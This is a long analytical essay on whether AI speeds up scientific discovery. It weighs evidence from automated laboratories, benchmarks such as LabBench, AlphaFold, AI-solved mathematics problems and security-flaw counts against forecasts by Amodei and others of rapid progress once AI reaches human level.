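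In a review of materials research, *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how many experiments it took to reach a given result when an algorithm chose each one and when researchers used a simpler method. The algorithms reduced the number of experiments by a median factor of six, and they tended to save more when there were more variables to adjust. In one simulation built from real data on metal films, an algorithm needed 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random samples.

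The sixfold reduction in experiments was usually measured against random choice, so a good chemist would probably gain less. Doing a sixth as many experiments may also save no time. A laboratory with enough equipment can run all its random samples at once, but an algorithm that learns as it goes has to wait for results before choosing the next test.

### AI's judgement about experiments

An algorithm can adjust the ingredients of a metal film because someone has already listed the ingredients and defined success. Most research requires broader judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) tests how well AI agents decide what a biology laboratory should do next, using 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the scientists knew at the time and had to commit to a next step. Graders then scored its answer on 20 to 22 criteria based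 on what the laboratory had decided.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents did much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

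In one task, a compound that kills cells had also set off a strong early signal inside them, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. With similar hints, GPT-6 Astra also made the right choice on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, though it attempted each only once.

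The agents therefore seem to have much of the necessary knowledge but often fail to apply it. But people who already knew the answer wrote the hints, and knowing what to pay attention to is a large part of the skill. The scoring may also be too harsh in places, because an agent loses marks for a sensible plan that differs from the laboratory's. Gamow Labs, which created the test, hopes to produce more such tasks for AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to show that the developers' models need them.

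AI sometimes chooses which drugs to test better than an expert does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. He chose two, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the AI's drugs helped and neither of his did. This is a single case involving five drugs, and the company that makes the system chose to report it. The LabBench results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that judgement about experiments is still scarce, at least among the models available in September.

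An AI at the level of a good scientist would by definition have this judgement, and its owner could copy the AI. But the judgement may be slow to teach. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that a computer can check a mathematical solution almost instantly and for almost no money, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI that practises choosing experiments therefore has to learn from few results, which arrive late and contain errors. Old laboratory records would give it faster practice, but they show only the results of the experiments that scientists chose to run.

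### Learning more from existing data

Scientists might not need a new experiment if they could learn more from existing data. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world where people as clever as Einstein are a thousand times as common as in ours. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. After a month and a half they stop, and the world's scientists spend ten years studying the roughly four million bits. They are left with two theories, that the pattern is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules.

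Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, but thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A test that splits the possibilities into two equally probable halves reaches this limit, and even a small photograph contains millions of bits.

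But most of those bits are irrelevant to any particular question. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by only about one part in a billion in how they describe a falling apple, which is too small a difference for a webcam with a thousand rows of pixels to record. A superintelligence could not decide between the theories from those three frames, however long it thought. Yudkowsky claims only that it would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely alternative to Newton's theory.

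His story also shows how much new data can help. Ten years of work do not settle which of the two theories is right. Then the stars flicker again. The first 128 bits, just over two minutes of data, fit the five-dimensional space but look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The next picture arrives a decade later and forces a major change to the surviving theory.

The history of general relativity supports both sides. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but few physicists thought explaining this required a new theory of gravity. Einstein explained the drift with his theory in 1915, using data that were more than half a century old. Most physicists accepted the theory only after astronomers used the 1919 eclipse to measure how much the Sun bends starlight.

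Researchers can also miss useful connections between findings in separate papers. King describes how, in 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Some papers linked the condition to blood thickness, and others reported that fish oil affects blood thickness, but no published work had connected fish oil with Raynaud's. Swanson made the connection by reading, but only a trial on patients could show whether fish oil helped.

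Google DeepMind gives a recent example involving its AI system Co-Scientist. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had spent nearly ten years working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. If the team had had that list at the start, they would still have had to test the top explanation, but they might have avoided years of following other leads.

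### Discoveries that came late

Amodei thinks many discoveries could have come much earlier. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these account for more than half of its progress. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come ten or more times as often. He notes that a small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He adds that many of the projects were small and cheap, and that scientists often ignored promising ideas for years.

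The history of CRISPR gene editing, his main example, suggests how much better thinking could have shortened the 25-year delay. Japanese researchers reported strange repeated DNA in 1987. In 2005, several teams noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Noticing this required a large collection of viral DNA sequences, which did not exist in 1987. An experiment in 2007 showed that bacteria use these stretches to fight viruses, and in 2012 researchers showed how to direct the system to cut a chosen piece of DNA.

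Better thinking might have closed much of the gap between 2007 and 2012, and perhaps saved a few years before 2005. It could not have produced the missing viral sequences, though it might have led someone to collect them sooner. The successful projects are also a biased sample. In hindsight, a cheap project that succeeded clearly deserved support, but at the time it was one of many, and most of the others led nowhere.

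Still, Amodei's argument can hold even if some discoveries don't come decades early. If scientists already have the evidence for a hundred useful discoveries, millions of AI researchers might make many of them within a few years. Progress could then be very fast at first and slow as they used up the existing evidence.

### Replacing experiments with calculation

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known case of a computer replacing an experiment. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape by experiment, biologists usually grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, or freeze the protein and examine it with an electron microscope. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals.

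In principle, a computer could calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. Atoms vibrate so quickly that the calculation must use steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold therefore requires 500 billion steps, each starting from the result of the last. At 5,000 steps a second, this takes more than three years. The simulation would run about 100 billion times slower than nature, whereas Kelly assumed that simulations run faster.

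AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. The system learned how sequences relate to shapes, and also used the sequences of related proteins from different species. According to King, DeepMind's public database now has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, or over a thousand for every experimental structure in the training data.

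AlphaFold could save so many experiments only because biologists had already spent half a century determining protein structures by experiment. Few other fields have an archive of results as large, accurate and consistent. A field without one would first have to produce the data, and AI could speed that up only as far as the experiments allowed. AlphaFold's success depended on an archive that happened to suit the question, so it is weak evidence that AI will soon replace most experiments in other fields.

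AlphaFold's predictions also leave a lot unanswered, because many proteins change shape as they work and some have no fixed shape. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers can see where they still need an experiment. Google DeepMind says nobody has yet found a way to produce equally reliable confidence estimates for more open-ended scientific reasoning.

Even a perfectly accurate protein structure does not show whether blocking the protein will cure a disease or whether a drug that blocks it is safe. If a ten-year drug project spends one year finding a structure and AlphaFold removes that year, the project becomes about 1.1 times as fast. AlphaFold saves a much larger share of the time for biologists whose whole project was to find the structure.

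Predictions are most reliable when they fill gaps between measurements. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, gave Co-Scientist a few images of engineered bacteria. Co-Scientist predicted the bacteria's swarming patterns at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. A laboratory could use such a model to measure fewer doses, but it would have more reason to doubt a prediction about a different species or a much higher dose, where no nearby measurement could reveal an error.

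### Robots that run around the clock

Robots may be able to do more of the experiments that researchers can't avoid. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new materials for uses such as batteries. Its robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the results with X-rays, and an AI agent uses each result to plan the next experiment. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

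Working day and night accounts for a factor of about 4.4 in this speedup. A robot doesn't shorten the several hours that some powders need in an oven, so the remaining factor of about 23 has to come from faster handling and analysis or from working on many samples at once.

The robots also need help. When a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work, the system alerts a graduate student, who may be able to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. The researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could press its start button. People still choose the direction of the research.

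Checking the results has been harder than producing them. In 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days, but other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The team corrected its claims about novelty and results in January 2026, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats the A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a system can work together, but does not rely on its count of new materials. An error in an automated laboratory's analysis can recur hundreds of times before anyone notices.

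### A protein recipe in six rounds

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a more detailed account of an automated laboratory. They wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed the mixtures and Ginkgo's robots tested them on plates with 384 small wells. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

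In six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

The robots increased the number of tests much more than the number of rounds. Each mixture needed about 20 hours to react, so six rounds of reactions took at least five days. The other six months or so went on designing batches, preparing chemicals, running hundreds of plates through shared machines and improving the procedure. A laboratory that could complete a round every two days would have time for about 90 rounds in six months. Better automation could still save a great deal of time in this kind of work, because the reactions themselves took so little of it.

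People also contributed to the result. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the chemicals, changed several solutions that the machines could not measure out accurately, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Between the third and fourth rounds, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the best published recipe. Performance then jumped, so we cannot tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's designs.

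GPT-5 also made mistakes that no chemist would. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model once included so many ingredients that it specified a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed but ran the experiments anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the team demonstrated the improvement with one protein and one type of cell extract, and that the work required human oversight.

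### From one recipe to general laboratories

Google's tests with Co-Scientist show that careful planning can sometimes replace repeated attempts. Schmidgall and colleagues asked a Gemini model to adapt recipes for growing semiconductor films one molecule thick to the equipment in a particular laboratory. It did so in minutes, and the laboratory successfully grew three different films on the first attempt. If a laboratory usually needs five attempts, a recipe that works the first time saves the time and materials of the other four.

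The harder problem of finding a safer way to make MXenes took much more work. Chemists usually make these very thin materials with toxic chemicals. The team used Co-Scientist with a partly automated reactor, which produced a layered material that resembled the target, but the team has not confirmed its atomic structure. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that people led this work and gave the system 25 rounds of feedback.

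Existing automated laboratories can also do only a narrow range of experiments. Ginkgo's protein system, for example, can't bake ceramics as the A-Lab does. King notes that people choose the instruments, materials and permitted actions in advance, and that the systems rarely invent new kinds of experiment. Human-level AI could help to design more flexible robots, but someone would have to build them. Google DeepMind says that automated laboratories are expensive, still at an early stage and suited to only some fields.

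In the constant-elasticity function, building automated laboratories increases K, the supply of experimental resources, which raises the ceiling on the pace of research. Choosing better tests has a similar effect without new equipment, because each experiment becomes more valuable. AI could do both at once. But adding all experiments together in K assumes that a thousand short experiments can replace a long one, which is often false for questions that take a long time to test.

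### Fewer rounds and shorter rounds

For research in which each test depends on the last, we can write the total time as

T = N × (w + h)

N is the number of rounds, w is the time the natural process takes in each round, and h is the time people or machines spend preparing, handling and analysing. Researchers can reduce N by choosing tests better and making better use of old data, and they can reduce h with robots and fast AI. A good simulation removes whole rounds, but only where researchers have reason to trust it.

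The table applies this to two invented projects. The first is a search for a new material, with 60 rounds that each need one day in the oven and six days of other work. The second is a search for a treatment that makes mice live longer, with three rounds that each need three years of waiting and six months of other work.

| Change | New material | Treatment for ageing mice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 days | 10.5 years |
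| Better tests (10 rounds for the material, 1 for the mice) | 70 days | 3.5 years |
| Automation (half a day of other work for the material, none for the mice) | 90 days | 9 years |
| Both | 15 days | 3 years |

The search for a material becomes 28 times as fast. The search for a treatment becomes 3.5 times as fast and cannot get any faster without a different kind of test. Automation alone hardly speeds up the mouse project. Finding the right treatment at the first attempt helps a lot, but that is very hard while nobody understands ageing well enough to predict what will work.

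The remaining option is to reduce w by measuring something that changes sooner. Amodei suggests that AI might invent ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. A blood test that predicted a mouse's lifespan after three months would let researchers run twelve rounds in the time they now need for one. But they would first have to show that the prediction holds, which means waiting for some mice to die. For people, the same check could take decades, unless earlier studies had stored blood samples from volunteers whose later health is on record. An AI could then start the analysis at once. However, a new treatment might change the test result without changing how long people live, and only a long trial could rule that out.

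## Where AI has and has not sped up research

If experiments hold research back, AI should have sped up progress much more in fields where a computer can check the results than in fields that need a laboratory. The evidence from 2026 fits this. Mathematicians have seen a greater number of famous problems solved in six months than in the previous three decades, and nothing like that has happened in biology. But AI is also easier to train where a computer can check its results, so it may be doing less in laboratories partly because it is worse at laboratory science.

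### Famous problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The 2026 rate is equivalent to 64 a year, which is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the old average.

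The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. All the points in doubt lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a sliver of the strip that narrows with height. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof by an OpenAI model that excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Six weeks after OpenAI released it, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

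Obscure problems can stay listed as open for years after someone solves them, so counts of newly solved problems are more reliable for famous ones. Quanta Magazine reports that a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Nobody is likely to have overlooked a solution to one of the 100 most-discussed problems in mathematics.

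The rate can't last, though, because at 64 a year the other 68 problems would run out in about 13 months. AI may have quickly solved the problems already within its reach, in which case the rest will take longer. The problems counted are also famous ones, and a famous problem may have no use outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the results OpenAI released in October, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually prove useful if mathematicians came to understand them.

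AI does more than find counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that a statement always holds. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In August, the mathematician Tim Gowers had already noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that AI could prove difficult statements. He did not think it was better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because an AI that good would also be fast enough to produce a flood of results, and there had been no such flood. Two months later, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in one day.

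### What cheap checking makes possible

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. Most of the other results solve special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 per full solution.

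A method that fails 94% of the time is useful only if somebody can easily pick out the successes. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, but that is much less work than following a 199-page proof. For results without a Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the argument. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

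The rise in solved problems is larger than the tenfold limit that Duraisamy's guess implied for pure mathematics. But his limit applies to the time a single project takes, and OpenAI's model could work on thousands of problems at once. Mathematics suits this approach because each new attempt needs only more computing power. A biologist trying 4,000 ideas at once would need 4,000 sets of cells or animals.

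A problem can remain hard for AI even when a computer can check the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI systems on 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, chosen for interest and difficulty. Each system had $300 to spend per problem and had to answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Solving the rest would require better AI or more spending on each problem.

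### Software flaws and faster algorithms

Computers can also check whether a security flaw is real, since an attack on a test copy of the program either works or fails. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records from several fields and looks for a change of pace around January 2026. It finds the sharpest change in the discovery of security flaws.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
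|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Many of the additional flaws are minor. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of known flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had used rose by 10%. Attackers often start using a flaw months after its discovery, so the second figure may catch up. Even so, finding ten times as many flaws can be much less than ten times as useful.

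The same records show that the search for faster algorithms has not clearly sped up, which is surprising because faster algorithms are among the easiest results to check. In one public contest, programmers try to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. An AI system cut the record by 23%, to about two seconds, but earlier improvements had been as large. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and is not improving faster now.

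These algorithms should have improved much faster if being easy to check were enough to speed up a field. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests several possible reasons why they haven't. Companies may have spent less on them than on finding security flaws, where Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing them. AI may also be worse at optimisation than at finding flaws. Companies may keep their best algorithms secret, which would help to reconcile these records with METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Programmers may also have already found most of the large improvements to a program like Stockfish. The records end in August, so they miss any effect of models released since then.

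### Hours saved in science

Scientists outside mathematics also use AI heavily, but they report smaller gains. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, draws on 15 million anonymous exchanges with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. On average they report saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

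A scientist who can do 40 hours' work in 33 with AI gets about 1.2 times as much done, but she also has to check what the AI produces. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that almost nine in ten of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already allow for checking, and she spends a quarter of them (an hour and 45 minutes) on it, she gets about 1.15 times as much done.

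About 44% of the scientists surveyed also said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, rising to almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering. These answers support the idea that tests have become scarcer relative to ideas, but more than half of the scientists reported no such change.

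The survey has other weaknesses. Its 637 participants all lived in the United States or Britain and came from online panels, which may attract people who already use a lot of AI. Participants estimated their own time savings, and hours saved don't measure discoveries. A scientist might save no time and still make a better discovery because AI gave her the idea. About half of the participants also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the saved time may go into less important research.

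Health and life scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. Codreanu told Gamble that in a laboratory science, checking an AI's prediction often means doing the experiment. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that before an experiment can start, a biologist may have to breed mice for many months to get the right genes, queue for a shared instrument, or wait for lawyers at two universities to agree on how to share samples.

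### Enzymes and proteins

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, equivalent to ten working years for one person. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody yet knew in early October what the system does. Biologists can guess what a DNA sequence does if it resembles sequences they already understand, but they have to confirm the guess with experiments on the enzymes or on living cells.

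It is unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that a team there had made essentially the same finding and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Either way, the search took less than a day, and learning what the enzymes do has taken longer.

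Proteins designed by OpenAI's models have been tested in the laboratory. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how these general-purpose models designed proteins to attach to five chosen targets, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*.

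This success rate is of the same order as the 6% of mathematics problems that OpenAI's model fully solved, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Binding tests are quick for biology experiments, and robots can run hundreds at once, so a low success rate is acceptable here too.

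But a protein that binds its target is only an early step towards a drug, unlike a solved mathematics problem, which is a finished result. An 11% success rate would be much more expensive at the later stages, because each failure could mean paying for an unsuccessful clinical trial.

### Scarce experiments or weaker AI

These results fit the claim that experiments are the bottleneck, but they would also fit if AI were worse at laboratory science, because AI gets the most practice where its attempts are cheap to score. Suppose a model needs a million scored attempts to become good at something. If a computer can check each attempt for one cent, the total is $10,000. If each attempt needs a $100 laboratory test, the total is $100 million, and the results arrive weeks later. A model with less practice at laboratory science would speed it up less, even if laboratories could run many more experiments.

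There is good evidence that AI is weaker at choosing experiments. In LabBench, AI agents interpreted past experiments much better than they chose new ones. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses in the survey might mean that AI is producing good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or that it is producing mediocre ones not worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

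The gap also looks larger than it is because results take longer to appear in some fields than in others. Most of the advances in mathematics came in the second half of 2026, and a proof can appear within days of the release of the model that wrote it. If the same models had made drug discovery ten times as productive in July, hardly any of the new drugs would have finished their first human trials by December. We therefore can't tell from the lack of new medicines whether AI has changed the early stages of drug research.

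If the gap exists mostly because AI is still worse than people at choosing experiments, laboratory science should speed up considerably once AI matches them, and the evidence from 2026 understates how much human-level AI would help. If the gap exists mostly because experiments are scarce, human-level AI would add to the backlog of untested ideas, and discoveries would come only a little faster.

The explanations also overlap, because expensive experiments slow both the training of an AI scientist and the research it then does. But a developer might have to pay for the training only once, while every new drug needs its own trials.

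### How to tell them apart

A laboratory could start by testing a random sample of its backlog of hypotheses. Suppose one in ten of its hypotheses proved correct before it had AI. If about ten of 100 sampled hypotheses prove correct, the ideas are as good as before and the laboratory lacks the capacity to test them all. If only one does, most of the backlog is not worth testing. The laboratory would also have to check that the correct ideas are as important as the old ones, since AI may favour hypotheses that are likely to be true but teach scientists little.

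A stronger test would compare AI with leading scientists. Both would see the same data and choose the same number of experiments. Technicians would then run the experiments without knowing who had chosen each one. The table shows how many useful results each explanation predicts if 10% of AI's choices succeed. The 30% figure for the scientists is invented.

| | AI chooses 100 tests | AI chooses 200 tests | Experts choose 100 tests |
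|---|---|---|---|
| AI's judgement matches the experts' | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| AI's judgement is weaker | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Doubling the number of tests doubles the results in both rows, so giving laboratories more robots and measuring their output would not settle the question. The rows differ only in the last column. If experts got no more from 100 tests than AI did, raising AI's judgement to the human level would not help, and the laboratory would need more tests. If experts got three times as much, AI that matched them could triple the laboratory's output without new equipment.

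Researchers could run this comparison within months on protein binding or cell cultures. It would take years for ageing or dementia, and skill at choosing quick experiments might not carry over to slow ones. Researchers could run a faster but less reliable version using old records, by having AI and experts predict the results of experiments that a laboratory has finished but not published.

Developers could also track the share of tests that succeed as AI improves, using a fixed set of targets much as Adamczewski and Bloom use a fixed set of problems. If the share of protein designs that bind rose from 11% to 50% on the same targets, the AI's weak design ability would have been part of the problem. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so better design can raise the number of successful proteins per test to at most about nine times its starting level. After that, a laboratory could get more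 successful proteins only by running more tests.

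## How fast technology would advance during a long human-level period

Forecasts for a world with plentiful human-level AI range from a modest speed-up to a century of progress in ten years. Forecasters mostly agree that thinking would be abundant, but they disagree about how many experiments progress requires, how quickly institutions would change, and how much it would matter if AI passed human level.

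### A century of progress in ten years

Amodei forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on what human biologists might achieve this century without AI, so we can check parts of the forecast against existing trends. The advances he lists include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

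Some of these goals go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year in recent decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, but he thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible, which would take about 150 years at the same rate. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, mostly because fewer people died young, and he accepts that slowing ageing needs different methods. He also concedes that researchers might double the lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

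He estimates a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because fitting a century of progress into one year would require animal experiments, new microscopes and expensive laboratories to all work on the first attempt. He thinks a very effective drug could get through development and trials in about a year. At that pace, researchers could make several attempts in a decade, learning from each, but only one in a single year. The one-year estimate suits drugs that show their effect within months, so it is not much help with dementia.

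MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with a different argument. They expect the amount of thinking available to grow so quickly that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect progress to speed up more in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development.

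If human research effort kept growing by 4% a year, it would be about 50 times as large after a century, and the later discoveries in that century would depend on the extra effort. Making the same discoveries in a decade would take about ten times today's effort at the start and 500 times at the end, assuming that twice the effort gives twice the pace. If AI research effort began equal to the human total and grew tenfold a year, it would pass 500 times that total in under three years.

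The need for experiments makes the target much harder to reach. Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments stays fixed. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, thinking would have to increase 250,000-fold to raise effective research 500-fold, which would take about five and a half years if AI effort grew tenfold a year. At a σ of 0.83, effective research could never rise more than 32-fold, however much thinking increased, and the pace of progress would fall below ten times today's after about 30 years' worth of progress. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires either that thinking can replace experiments quite easily or that the supply of experiments grows greatly.

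### If AI kept getting smarter

The AI in Amodei's forecast starts out somewhat more capable than the best people and seems to stay at that level for five to ten years. Critics object that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving. They expect AI to become far more intelligent, faster and more numerous over those years, and to change much more than biology.

In a footnote, Amodei says he thinks powerful AI will probably create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the returns to extra intelligence diminish. He predicts that going past human level would add little to the speed of science outside AI, because other limits would already be holding it back, but he doesn't predict a plateau in AI itself.

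Benjamin Jones's weak-link model shows when this would be true. In it, improving machines by 1% speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. With a share of one third, a 10% improvement makes research about 3% faster. If machines do half the tasks, bottlenecks are as strong as he found in the median field, and machines become 100 times as productive at those tasks, laboratories would move their money to the remaining tasks and the machines' share would fall to about 5%. Another 10% improvement would then make research only 0.5% faster.

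But if those machines also took over more tasks and came to do 90% of them, their share would rise back to about 31%. So Amodei's answer holds if smarter AI only does the same work better. His critics think it would find ways round the slow steps, perhaps with robots that run experiments much faster or with new kinds of instruments. They doubt anyone can be confident that no such way exists, because AI could put more thought into the problem than civilisation has put into any subject.

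Some of the critics' own forecasts are extreme. If AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and humanity then went as fast as possible, one critic would expect energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. Energy production would have to double about every three months for eight years, and would reach about a million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The objection is much weaker during a plateau, because individual AIs stay near human level by definition. Amodei's essay is then one of the few detailed forecasts that fit the case, whatever his reason for leaving out smarter AI. Part of the objection still applies, because millions of human-level engineers might also find ways around many of the slow steps, given ten years.

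### Institutions that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change will do more than AI's capabilities to determine how fast society changes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly rather than plateau, and they give no figure for the speed-up. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. That is a little unfair, since he counts laws and habits among the limits on AI, though he does expect AI to get round them sooner than Kapoor and his colleagues do.

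The two forecasts also measure different things. Amodei mostly counts discoveries and treatments, while Kapoor and his co-authors look at what happens when people use them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. After the first power stations opened in the 1880s, American factories took about four decades to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors, partly because owners had to rearrange the buildings.

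Suppose a technology takes 10 years to invent and 20 to spread. Inventing it ten times as fast shortens the total from 30 years to 21, so the whole process is only 1.4 times as fast, and few people would be using the technology by the end of a ten-year plateau. Medicines may spread faster than this. Amodei points out that doctors and patients generally use a drug once it has been developed.

Some institutional delays are small and easy to identify. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Other delays come from the time people need to think. They write that speeding up technology tenfold without speeding up people would be like giving everyone only one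 hour and forty minutes awake each day to deal with it.

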